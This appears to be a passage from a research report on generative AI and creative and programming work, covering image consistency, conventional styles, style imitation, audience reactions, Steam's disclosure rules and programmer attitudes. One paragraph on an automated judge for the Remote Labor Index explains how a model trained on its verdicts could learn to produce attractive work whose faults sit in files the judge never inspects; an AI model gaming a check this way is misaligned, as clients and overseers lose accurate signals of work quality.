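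Teams have similar trouble. One of the animation makers interviewed for *AnimAgents* (2025) had ChatGPT write prompts in a single style, but the pictures from Midjourney still did not match. Another often had to redo everything after revising early work. In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), designers spend time on repetitive corrections because general AI tools miss a project's particular style.

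Needing pictures that match also increases the number a buyer must generate and check. If only one picture in fifty fits the rest of the book, 20 tries have about a one-in-three chance of producing a usable one. For a 99 per cent chance, the buyer would need about 228 tries for each picture, or about 3,400 for a book of 15. Software may do some of the choosing. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) describes a system that makes several candidates for each picture and ranks them automatically. It kept characters more consistent than written descriptions alone did. Checking whether a character looks the same is easier to automate than judging whether a picture is good, because it is a narrower question.

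Much code needs very little checking. A researcher who wants one chart can compare it with the spreadsheet, then delete the program. A manager showing a mock-up of an app at a meeting doesn't need it to be secure. For work like this, a programmer has no more protection from AI than the illustrator of a single magazine picture, and arguably less than a concept artist whose drawings a modeller has to build from.

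### An automated judge of finished work

If AI could judge pictures and designs as reliably as tests check simple code, developers could train models on its verdicts and buyers could skip much of the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge work for the Remote Labor Index, whose official scores come from human evaluators. The agent opened the AI's and the professional's work in real software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its pass mark so that, across four older models, it accepted about the same share of projects as people did, 3.3 per cent.

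The judge accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, about 2.9 times the 6.25 per cent that people accepted. For Claude Opus 4.8 it accepted 18.8 per cent, about 2.3 times the 8.33 per cent that people accepted. A client who paid for every GPT-5.5 project the judge accepted would have found that people had rejected at least 65 per cent of them.

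The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project takes much the same skill as doing it. The judge would have had to open and inspect GPT-5.5's 3D model to discover that the bathroom picture did not show it, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D modeling software. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help researchers compare them. But training models on its judgments would be risky, because a model could learn to produce attractive work with faults in the files that the judge fails to inspect.

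### Paying people to check

People still have to check what tests and automated judges can't. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that this is bad for freelancers. Freelancers Rajpal interviewed describe clients who generate the work themselves, notice that it looks machine-made, and hire someone to correct it for less than they once paid for original work. Translators went through this earlier, when agencies began paying them a lower rate to correct machine translations, even though finding the errors in a fluent text can take more care than translating it from scratch. Rajpal expects correction work to erode freelancers' skills and better AI to eventually take it over.

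This position paper draws on unfinished interviews and doesn't measure how common the change is or how far pay has fallen. Correction also isn't always unpleasant. Kawa enjoyed repairing AI drafts more than drawing a whole book by hand, but as the author, Kawa could decide what counted as finished. A freelancer repairing a client's favourite picture has much less freedom.

Data from the freelance marketplace Upwork fit part of Rajpal's argument. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report that software testing's share of job posts rose by 0.58 percentage points from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while web development's fell by 1.98 points. They also found that fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher in AI-related posts than in other posts of the same kind. But AI-related posts include building chatbots and adding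 AI to apps, so the figure can't show whether correction work pays badly.

Where faults are expensive, AI can create a lot of work for people who check and repair. Forlini (2026) writes in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Even that may not be enough people. In November, a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked outages at several banks to botched security patches, and a security specialist told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

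## Commercial style: why conventional pictures are easy to replace

A commercial style is a conventional look, shared by many artists, that clients order because audiences already know it. Examples include stock illustrations of a smiling team around a laptop, the flat figures with long limbs on the websites of banks and software companies, the polished fantasy art in game advertisements, and anime-style character art. A studio's house style works the same way on a smaller scale. Every artist on a cartoon series, for example, draws the hero with the same eyes, regardless of their personal style.

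Clients have good reasons to want conventional pictures. Someone who glances at a conventional game icon can tell that the game is a fantasy game and not a puzzle. If an illustrator falls ill halfway through a set of forty pictures, another can finish it without a visible change in style. A marketing manager who orders the same kind of figures as every competitor is also unlikely to have to defend them to the board.

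These advantages let clients replace one illustrator with another long before AI could draw. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) argues that the freelance work most at risk is commodified, meaning narrow, repetitive, and easy to describe and compare, such as designing a basic logo. A client who can describe a job well enough to compare ten freelancers' offers can use most of that description as a prompt. The client can also check the result quickly, having seen hundreds of pictures like it.

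### How a generator learns a look

Image generators learn from pictures paired with descriptions. In the common method, the model learns how words relate to pictures and how to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by the description. Anime-style art provides an enormous number of examples, and they are similar because thousands of artists draw eyes and hair in much the same way. An illustrator with an unusual style and thirty pictures online gives the model much less to learn from.

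Developers often train the model further on people's ratings, and this favours typical pictures. Suppose ten people rate two pictures of castles on a scale of 1 to 10. Everyone gives the conventional castle a 7. Four people give the strange one a 10 and the other six give it a 3, for an average of 5.8. Training on the average pushes the model towards the conventional castle, even though four of the ten people much preferred the strange one.

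Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether training an image generator on general taste makes unusual pictures harder to get. They asked for deliberately unattractive effects, such as poor lighting or smudged, broken shapes, and compared each picture with one from a plain request for the same subject. With one version of the Flux image generator, heavily trained this way, asking for the effect made no difference or backfired about 64 per cent of the time. A program that scores pictures by average taste gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI pictures can reach 10 to 15.

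Image models can avoid the bias toward conventional pictures. Guo and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image could make both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well. But the bias helps clients who want a commercial style, because the model's default output is already close to what they need.

### Asking for a particular style

The simplest way to get a style is to name it in the prompt, and for a time many people named artists. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts and found that about a quarter named at least one artist. A name had less effect in a long prompt, where it competed with other instructions. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, names often had little or no effect, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training pictures. Su and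 colleagues note that such models may still produce the style if the user describes it instead of naming the artist.

A client can also supply reference pictures, and developers now treat matching their style as a standard skill. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) includes a task in which the model is shown several works by one artist and has to make a new one the artist might plausibly have made. This doesn't always work. Epoch AI found that Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered graph after studying many examples of Epoch's house style.

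Training a generator further on a small set of pictures can make it imitate their style more closely. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, made such add-ons for an older version of Flux and used a computer measure of style to compare the results with genuine works by 89 artists. The add-on raised the share of Monet imitations that scored closest to Monet from zero to 27 per cent. For the Japanese printmaker Sharaku, the share with the add-on was 97 per cent, so the method works far better for some artists than for others. A studio can therefore use its old drawings in a house style to train a generator to make new ones.

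### Why generated pictures look alike

Recent image generators still repeat themselves when a request is open-ended. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows three attempts by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to depict marriage, with recurring wedding rings and hearts. The model's pictures of freedom show open arms or released birds. Other models' pictures of the same words show that other imagery was possible.

Following instructions better doesn't solve this. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gave image generators neutral prompts and used an AI judge to score how stereotyped the pictures were, from 0 to 5. The same OpenAI model scored 3.49, the highest of four generators, although 99.6 per cent of its pictures matched the prompt. A generator can include everything in a client's brief and still fill in the rest with the most predictable choices.

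Generators also differ in their defaults. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares four open models and reports which words in automatic descriptions of their pictures best identify the model. These words include "warm", "dreamy" and "soft" for Hunyuan-Image, and "dark" for Qwen-Image. A client who always uses one generator may therefore get a recognisable look without choosing it.

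*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports the most extreme convergence, in an experiment without people. One model drew a picture, a second described it, and the first drew again from the description, for 100 rounds. Across 700 runs from varied starting points, the results gathered around 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". The models were older, open ones, and in commercial work an art director would have stepped in long before round 100. Human storytellers also drift towards the familiar when they pass a story along a chain. Still, the experiment suggests what could happen to a company that lets AI agents write the briefs, draw the pictures and approve them.

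Users also contribute to the sameness. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 3 million prompts and found that many people wanted colouring books, fantasy art or Christmas cards. Someone who orders a Christmas card with a robin in the snow presumably doesn't mind that it looks like other Christmas cards. A new brand that has to stand out on a shelf has more reason to mind, and so has a reason to hire an illustrator.

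### How well AI imitates individual artists

Current generators imitate some famous artists closely. Frochte asked four generators, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2, for pictures in the manner of eight historical artists. A computer measure could tell the genuine works of four of these artists apart from everyone else's, and it placed 88 of the 95 pictures imitating those four closest to the intended artist. It did so for only one of the 92 pictures imitating the other four.

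That second result is weak evidence about the generators, because the measure placed only two of 24 genuine works by those four artists correctly. It confused the imitations of Isaac Levitan mostly with the work of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter. Technique could also skew the measure. All the Goya works in the collection were etchings, and pictures generated without his name still counted as closest to Goya if the prompt asked for an etching. A client who only wants a Russian landscape doesn't need to tell Levitan from Shishkin, and may be no better at it than the measure.

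Living artists judge imitations of their own work more harshly. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), Dinu, Mihail and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate three works by each of twelve contemporary artists. The artists rated how much they recognised their own style in the results, giving an average of 3.58 out of 10. In *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), the researchers repeated the exercise with Google's Nano Banana. The average rose to 4.99, but the artists thought the new imitations had slightly less artistic value.

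When the imitations failed, they often lost the original's meaning. Ciprian Mureşan had drawn communist youths as rebels and villains to mock the propaganda of 1980s Romania. Both AI systems drew them as ordinary patriotic drummers, much as the propaganda would have. Dinu and colleagues also found that the imitations matched texture and colour much better than composition, but this is weaker evidence of failure because the prompt had asked for a different composition.

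The artists who graded the imitations were mostly gallery artists from the same circle, and they know their own work far better than any client. An imitation that the imitated artist grades at 5 could be close enough for a café menu. The artist Philip Patkowitsch said that the new imitations presented his work better, though he thought this was because they reused parts of the originals.

### When anime art became cheap

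In 2022, hackers stole and leaked an image generator that the company NovelAI had trained on anime pictures and launched only days earlier. The leak made pictures in this shared style almost free to produce. The model spread quickly in China, where few people had been able to use such systems. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses records from a large Chinese site for commissioning art. It compares the change in orders for anime character paintings with the change in orders for wallpaper pictures, which the leaked model could not make, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

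Zhang and colleagues report that, relative to wallpaper, the average price of anime paintings fell by 64 per cent, orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue rose by 56 per cent. These figures are consistent with one another if they are changes in logarithms, a common form for such estimates. In that case the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 per cent. The reported figures can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64 per cent fall in price and a 121 per cent rise in orders would lower revenue by about a fifth.

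The growth came from cheap personal orders, while the price and number of commercial orders stayed fairly stable. Artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders after it. So the leak made the style much cheaper without driving out the people who already sold it, at least in the roughly four months the records cover. The generator was also one of the first of its kind, and business clients in 2026 have much better ones.

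### Voice, ideas and a known name

Many illustrators conclude that AI makes skill in a shared style less valuable, and that artists should sell something else. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the art director Amber Day says her clients now care more about message and voice, because "styles can be replicated easier than ever now". Mohamed Danawi, who runs an illustration agency, sees more requests for illustrators who have ideas and can solve conceptual problems. Paul Ryding, in his 25th year as a freelancer, says he has never been busier and sells his work to clients as handcrafted.

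This advice has some merit. When an illustrator represents an article about pensions as a snail carrying a piggy bank, much of the paid work is coming up with the idea, and AI models still tend to reuse old ideas. A well-known name can also attract attention that an anonymous imitation can't. But the people giving the advice are mostly established, and Ryding and Danawi both have a commercial interest in human illustration.

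A distinctive style doesn't prevent imitation, and success can make it more likely. Studio Ghibli has one of the best-known looks in animation, and in 2025 turning their own photographs into Ghibli-style pictures became a craze among ChatGPT users. A famous artist has many pictures online for a model to learn from and a name that people think to include in a prompt. An obscure artist is less likely to be imitated, but only because fewer people want the style.

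This advice is hardest for beginners to follow. A young illustrator who draws forty flat figures for an insurance leaflet is paid while learning to draw hands, meet deadlines and handle difficult clients. Few people have a recognisable style at 22, and it is hard to develop one without paid practice. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which followed 17 Chinese digital painters for up to five years, cites research by Lu in which clients used the efficiency of AI to push down pay. Freelancers and early-career artists suffered most.

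Fame can't support a whole profession either. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) reports that well-known artists on DeviantArt, a large site for sharing and selling art, can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month. The 4,388 digital artists in its main sample were good enough for the site to have featured their work, but they averaged about 6,600 followers, while the most popular had 676,000. Kyle Webster, an illustrator who went to six conferences in a year, told Creative Boom that most of the freelancers he met who had no agent were struggling to find work. Even Lisa Sheehan, who is busier than ever, is now offered £350 for some covers, compared with the £450 or so she was paid fifteen years ago.

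### Artists who hid their work

Artists can try to keep their pictures away from AI developers, and DeviantArt gave them a reason to in November 2022. It introduced an image generator called DreamUp and made every artwork on the site available for training by default. After protests, it reversed the default within two days.

Lin compared those 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work an image generator can't replace so easily. None of them used AI, as far as Lin could tell. After the launch, the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works a month than if they had followed the craft artists' trend. They had averaged 1.43 works a month, so the drop was about one work every three months. The artists who also used Instagram showed no detectable change in their posting there. They were apparently making as much art as before and withholding some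 of it from DeviantArt.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A simpler statistical method gave a fall of 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. Some artists had closed their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true fall may be larger. But craft artists published slightly more after the launch, which widens the gap between them and digital artists. Digital artists may also have been reacting partly to Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which had appeared a few months earlier, although the steady posting on Instagram suggests that DeviantArt's decision mattered.

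Withholding pictures can do little for an artist who works in a commercial style. If one anime artist posts nothing, a developer can still train on the work of thousands of others who draw the same way. An artist with an unusual style has more to gain, because few other pictures show it. Lin found that more and less popular artists cut back by similar amounts, but did not measure how distinctive their work was.

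### Convention in code

Programmers usually want their code to look conventional. Many use a framework such as Ruby on Rails, a ready-made structure that determines where each part of a program goes. A new employee who knows Rails can find the code for an online shop's refund page on their first morning. A colleague who organised code in a highly personal way would slow everyone down, and the shop's customers would never see the difference.

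Conventional code, like conventional pictures, is easy to generate because the model has seen many similar examples. *The Vibe-Automation of Automation* (2026) argues that training on average preferences produces images that are attractive but generic, and code that works but has an uninspired design. The comparison is fair, but uninspired design matters less in code, since most companies would be happy with an uninspired refund page that never lost money.

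There is good evidence that AI is making code more alike, mainly on the surface. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 92 per cent by May 2026.

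The names of variables and the routines for loading data and drawing charts also became more similar, but Burtch found no clear narrowing in how contestants approached the problems. He attributes this to people telling the AI which method they want and leaving the details to it. The contests reward originality, so the finding may not apply to ordinary office programming. However, approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more signs of AI use.

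A client who asks an image generator for a ferryman on a lake and specifies nothing else lets it choose the light, the pose and the expression, which are much of what an illustrator sells. A programmer who lets AI choose variable names gives up almost nothing that a customer would pay for. The danger in shared code is mainly technical, because one fault in a popular component can affect everyone who relies on it.

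Programmers are more often protected by their knowledge of a particular company. Stephany makes a similar point about freelancers: a developer may use AI to write the code but still has to understand the client's business problem to know which solution will work. At the online shop, one engineer may remember that the warehouse software rejects any order with more than 99 items, and that the last attempt to fix this broke the invoices. This knowledge makes the engineer harder to replace, somewhat as a personal voice does for an illustrator. But a coding agent can read the company's code and documents, so programmers are protected mostly by what they know that nobody has written down.

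An illustrator can take a recognisable style to the next client, while a programmer who changes jobs leaves behind much of what they know about their employer's software. But a programmer doesn't need to be famous to have this knowledge, because every company with old software has its own peculiarities that somebody has to know.

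## Whether clients, audiences and colleagues accept AI work

A picture from an image generator can be cheap, accurate and attractive and still go unused because somebody refuses it. An illustration usually has to satisfy four parties, any of whom can reject it: the illustrator (who decides whether to use AI at all), the art director, the client who pays, and the audience. Code similarly has to satisfy the programmer, the engineering lead and the company that pays, but the people who use the software rarely have an opinion about its code. A customer of the online shop can't tell whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code behind the checkout page.

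People also act on guesses about how others will react to AI work. An art director who doesn't personally object to AI may still reject it because readers might complain, and an illustrator may avoid using it because the art director might object. A fairly small number of vocal readers can therefore affect commissions they never see.

### Artists and the people who hire them

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026, including illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists. About three quarters made their living mainly from art. Thirty-five joined through flyers at a professional convention or through artists the researchers trusted. The other 343 answered invitations on social media and had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio.

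Eighty-five per cent of respondents never use generative AI in their work, and 88 per cent never use it to make images. Ninety-nine per cent dislike it, and 92 per cent dislike it strongly. Those who do use it often use it for tasks other than making art. One designer asks ChatGPT for marketing keywords, and a 3D artist uses AI to transcribe meetings. Several tried image generators early on but stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned that developers had trained the systems on artists' work without permission.

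The sample almost certainly leans towards opponents of AI. The first author, a professional illustrator, recruited partly through personal networks. Respondents were unpaid, and the invitation said the survey was about effects on the workplace, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people with strong negative views. Of the 372 who gave a location, 218 lived in the United States.

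Adobe, which sells AI tools to artists, got very different results in its survey *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), which covers nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan. Illustrators and artists were among the most cautious groups, but 34 per cent of them used AI daily and 42 per cent were excited about it, while 25 per cent were sceptical or opposed. Neither survey used a random sample. It seems safe to conclude that illustrators like AI less than photographers or graphic designers do, but not that nearly all of them refuse it.

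The artists' clients and superiors were much more divided than the artists. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, roughly a third of respondents said the people they worked for encouraged AI, a third said those people discouraged it, and 32 per cent said neither. Some in the last group answered that way because their clients disagreed with each other. One illustrator reported that publishers strictly enforce a ban on AI while advertising uses more and more of it.

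Clients who discouraged AI worried mainly about copyright, quality and their reputation, and some also worried about confidentiality. One illustrator stopped using Adobe's software for fear that Adobe would use a client's pictures for training. Most of the artists who reported discouragement were freelancers or dealt directly with clients. Encouragement came more often from employers, who expected AI to save time. One artist's former boss said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai".

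The way artists are paid may explain much of this pattern. An employer who pays a salary benefits from every hour AI saves. A publisher who pays £350 for a cover gains little if the illustrator generates it in an hour, but still bears the risk that readers or lawyers will object. Publishers who are happy with AI can also generate covers themselves, which removes them from surveys of artists and their clients. The share who discourage AI is therefore probably lower than a third among everyone who needs a picture.

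Other people in the trade can be stricter about AI than the client. A scientific illustrator and concept artist told Jiang and colleagues that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch using AI, and a digital artist said most conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell prints. In *AI in the Creative Industries*, a survey by the recruitment firm Major Players, one in three creative professionals reported client concerns about AI, and about as many thought clients still preferred work made only by people.

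These attitudes haven't made artists feel safe. Eighty per cent of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed say they compete with generative AI. Ninety per cent say it has reduced their opportunities to earn, 75 per cent that it has made their job or client base less secure, and 54 per cent that it has lowered their income. Sixty-one per cent are pessimistic about the future of their career, and 17 per cent are optimistic. Sixty-five per cent have seen no change in deadlines, while 33 per cent now get less time. The answers about income depend on each artist's view of the cause, and an artist who loses a client can't always tell whether AI, a cheaper rival or a smaller budget is to blame.

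### The same picture under two labels

People are poor at recognising AI pictures and tend to like them when they aren't labelled. In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones came from people. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made.

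Respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. Even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent of the favourites were AI-made, compared with 60 per cent among those most positive about it. In every opinion group, at least a third of respondents chose an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it. The respondents were blog readers, who aren't a cross-section of the public, and the AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably better than what an ordinary client would get.

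Telling people that a picture is AI-made lowers their opinion of it. De Rooij (2025) pooled experiments in a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, and found that the label had a small negative effect on how people perceived features such as colour (six studies) and on enjoyment and emotion (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on the meaning and skill they found in the work (26 studies).

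By the usual convention, a small effect is about 0.2 of a standard deviation and a moderate one about 0.5. If we pick one rating at random from people who were told a person made the picture, and one from people who were told AI did, the first will be higher about 50 per cent of the time with no effect, 56 per cent with a small effect and 64 per cent with a moderate one. So an AI label lowers a picture's ratings somewhat, but many people who are told AI made it will still like it more than others who are told a person did.

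The penalty also varies a lot. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that older participants showed more bias than younger ones, and that experiments found more bias online than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which may provoke a stronger reaction than an illustrator using AI for part of a picture. The experiments date from before October 2024, and attitudes may have softened or hardened since.

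The reason a company gives for using AI also affects how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI news images when the publisher said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs. This is a problem for most commercial clients, because they usually use AI to save money.

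### What people pay for and click on

A buyer who thinks less of a picture won't necessarily pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work. Readers rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but were willing to give up as much money and effort to finish it as when it had the human label. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), 40 per cent of the participants had said they would pay less for AI writing.

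Computer games are a useful test because they combine code with design. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 people in all. The people designing games started with a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, and had three rounds to instruct a coding agent to improve it. For the AI-only games, a language model gave the same agent a single instruction and could not test the result. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play the new version for at least a minute instead of the plain one, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

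In the first study, players offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by 180 people who worked in creative industries, including game developers and graphic designers, also earned less than the AI's, though these professionals had expected theirs to earn 17 cents more.

Telling players who had designed the games made no detectable difference to the AI's advantage, which across the studies was 6.8 cents when players didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Players who weren't told could not distinguish AI-designed games from human-designed ones. However, a coding agent had written every game, so the labels compared a person working with AI to AI working alone, and somebody who objects to all AI had no fully human-made game to prefer. The games were also anonymous and cost pennies, unlike a picture book bought as a gift.

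No comparable result settles the question for pictures. The research plan *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who know whether AI made a picture bid real money for a print of it. The researchers expect lower bids for AI work, although they build on an earlier working paper by Lane, Pickard and Walker whose title reports "consumer indifference between human and AI production".

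Advertising is a harsher commercial test, because viewers can scroll past an ad they dislike. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared ads using AI images with ads using human-made images that the same company had launched on the same day in the same campaign. The ads ran in 2023 without AI labels, and the AI images came from Stable Diffusion 2, now a very old generator. On average, both kinds of ad got clicks at about the same rate. AI images that didn't look like AI did better than human-made ones, while those that did look like AI had no advantage. Viewers took strong colours as a sign of AI and larger faces as a sign of human work.

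Newer studies find larger gains for AI. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which 0.98 per cent of viewers clicked on the AI images and 0.65 per cent clicked on a professional designer's. The designer was competing against AI images that a program had picked as the most likely to succeed.

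According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, ads created entirely by AI drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than ads by human experts, but telling viewers about the AI cut clicks by 31.5 per cent. HackerNoon reports that the 31.5 per cent is also relative to the human experts' ads. If so, where a human ad would get 1,000 clicks, an AI ad might get up to 1,190 without a label and 685 with one. That difference would give advertisers a strong motive to use AI without disclosing it. Compass Lexecon (2025) gives the loss as "up to" 31.5 per cent, so it may be smaller in other cases.

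People say they dislike AI ads more than their clicks suggest. The Next Web's *97% of marketers use AI daily* describes a report by Canva, which sells design software with AI features. In that report, 78 per cent of consumers preferred ads made by people, and almost all the marketing leaders used AI every day.

### When the public objects

Companies sometimes give way when audiences object to AI work. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew a Christmas advertisement after viewers objected to its AI production. Coca-Cola was also criticised for AI holiday ads. After months of complaints, the image-collecting site Pinterest gave users controls in October 2025 to filter out AI images in some categories, but did not ban them.

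In February 2025 almost 6,500 people signed an open letter demanding that the auction house Christie's cancel its first sale devoted to AI art, mainly because of how developers had trained the models. Brady (2025) reported that the sale went ahead, and it raised $728,784, according to Christie's page for *Augmented Intelligence* (2025).

Complaints about AI work probably matter more when they come from customers. McDonald's advertises to make the public like it, so an advertisement that draws complaints is useless even if most viewers don't mind. Christie's had less to fear, because few of the people who signed the letter to it would have bid at the auction. A novelist with a loyal readership is in a position closer to that of McDonald's, while a bank that needs a picture for an internal training course has even less to fear than Christie's did.

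Game studios sell directly to some of the most vocal critics of AI. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes an uproar in 2026 after players learned that the developer, Crystal Dynamics, had used some AI. The studio responded publicly. Larian had to respond as well, denying that it was replacing its concept artists.

### What games must disclose on Steam

The clearest rule on disclosure comes from Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games. Its owner, Valve, makes developers declare AI content on a form and shows the declaration to customers. Valve rewrote the form in January 2026. The new form, as quoted by GosuGamers, covers AI used in "creating content that ships with your game, and is consumed by players", including artwork, sound, narrative and translation. PC Gamer reports that the rule also covers marketing materials. It exempts tools that only make development more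 efficient, and Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* confirms that these include code helpers.

Suppose the game about the ferryman uses AI for its code and for a portrait on the loading screen. The developer must declare the portrait but not the code, even if a coding agent wrote all of it. The studio also has nothing to declare if it generates forty ferrymen as concept art and an artist then designs a different one, because players never see the generated pictures. This rule therefore protects a concept artist less than the illustrator who paints the loading screen, although news of AI concept art can still anger players.

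CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 63,600 games, the share declaring AI content rose from 1.7 per cent in January 2024 to 49.9 per cent in October 2026. At a festival of game demos in June, the share was only about a fifth (Washenko, 2026, *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*). Part of the increase may come from the number of new games made with AI. In November Valve changed its procedure for approving releases to deal with a backlog. Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, attributes the backlog to a surge in new titles, many of them created with AI.

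Half the developers of new games evidently decided that using AI was worth having to declare it, but their games may not be selling much. Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, reports that games with a declaration average fewer positive reviews, and that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to carry one. This doesn't show that the label put players off, because small studios account for most of the growth in declarations, and a game by two unknown developers would get few reviews with or without AI art.

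In *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* (Koselke, 2026), Tim Sweeney calls Steam's AI disclosure label a scarlet letter that makes success much harder. Sweeney heads the games company Epic, which runs a shop that competes with Steam. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) contrasts his view with those of the composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell, who say players should be told about AI use. Most of the industry seems to agree with them. In a March 2026 survey that Chen cites, 88.4 per cent of game workers supported disclosure, though nearly half disagreed with limiting it to content that players see or hear.

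### Programmers, employers and software buyers

Programmers use AI far more readily than artists, though they don't fully trust it. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the answers and only 33 per cent trusted it. Coding agents have improved a lot since then. Programmers can use a tool they don't trust because they can check its code by running tests.

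Employers also push for AI use. The software company that He and colleagues studied is one example, and Witiko describes colleagues who are increasingly forced to use AI. An engineering lead has little reason to insist on handwritten code, because customers can't see the code and AI makes it cheaper to write. All the players in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had designed games with the coding agent or knew that AI was involved, but most offered money for AI-written games.

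Users can still ignore software made with AI. Research reported by Fortune (2026) found that, after the release of Claude Code and Codex, coding agents had increased the number of new smartphone apps by about 160 per cent by April 2026, but the number with more than ten reviews fell significantly. The users probably didn't know or care who had written the code. There may have been too many apps for most of them to attract attention, or the extra ones may not have been very good.

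Some open-source projects refuse or restrict AI code. In April 2024 Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics, much the same concerns that artists report from publishers. The next month NetBSD, another volunteer-run operating system, began requiring written approval in advance for AI-generated code. Like publishers, these projects gain little when a contributor saves time, and their volunteers have to review whatever is submitted.

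Buyers of safety-critical software are cautious for a different reason. Airliner software normally has to follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires the developer to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. The standard doesn't forbid AI, but it requires the same evidence however the code was written. The cost of checking in the replacement condition therefore stays high even when generating the code is nearly free.

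Programmers who object to AI often sound like artists. Witiko regards code as a form of artistic expression, citing the title of Donald Knuth's textbook series, *The Art of Computer Programming*. On this view, programmers keep a culture alive by reading, writing and sharing code, which can be beautiful without being useful. AI threatens to take away the part of the job they love and, in time, their ability to do it. Programmers who never loved coding are no happier, according to Witiko, because employers expect more work from them for the same hourly rate.

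Witiko finds that the public largely sides with artists but is indifferent to programmers. Some people see programmers as expensive intermediaries whom companies can now do without, and their good pay doesn't help their case. A reader who feels cheated by an AI book cover can also leave a bad review, while few customers would feel cheated by an AI-coded refund page that worked.

### Hidden AI and false accusations

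Many artists and designers don't tell clients about the AI they use. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives in 103 countries by Envato, which sells stock assets and AI tools. Eighty-seven per cent used AI at work at least occasionally, and more than half of those users had used it on key client work without telling the client. Envato surveyed people in its own market and paid for the article, so the true share among illustrators may be much lower. The survey also doesn't distinguish designers who generated the final picture from those who only asked a language model for ideas.

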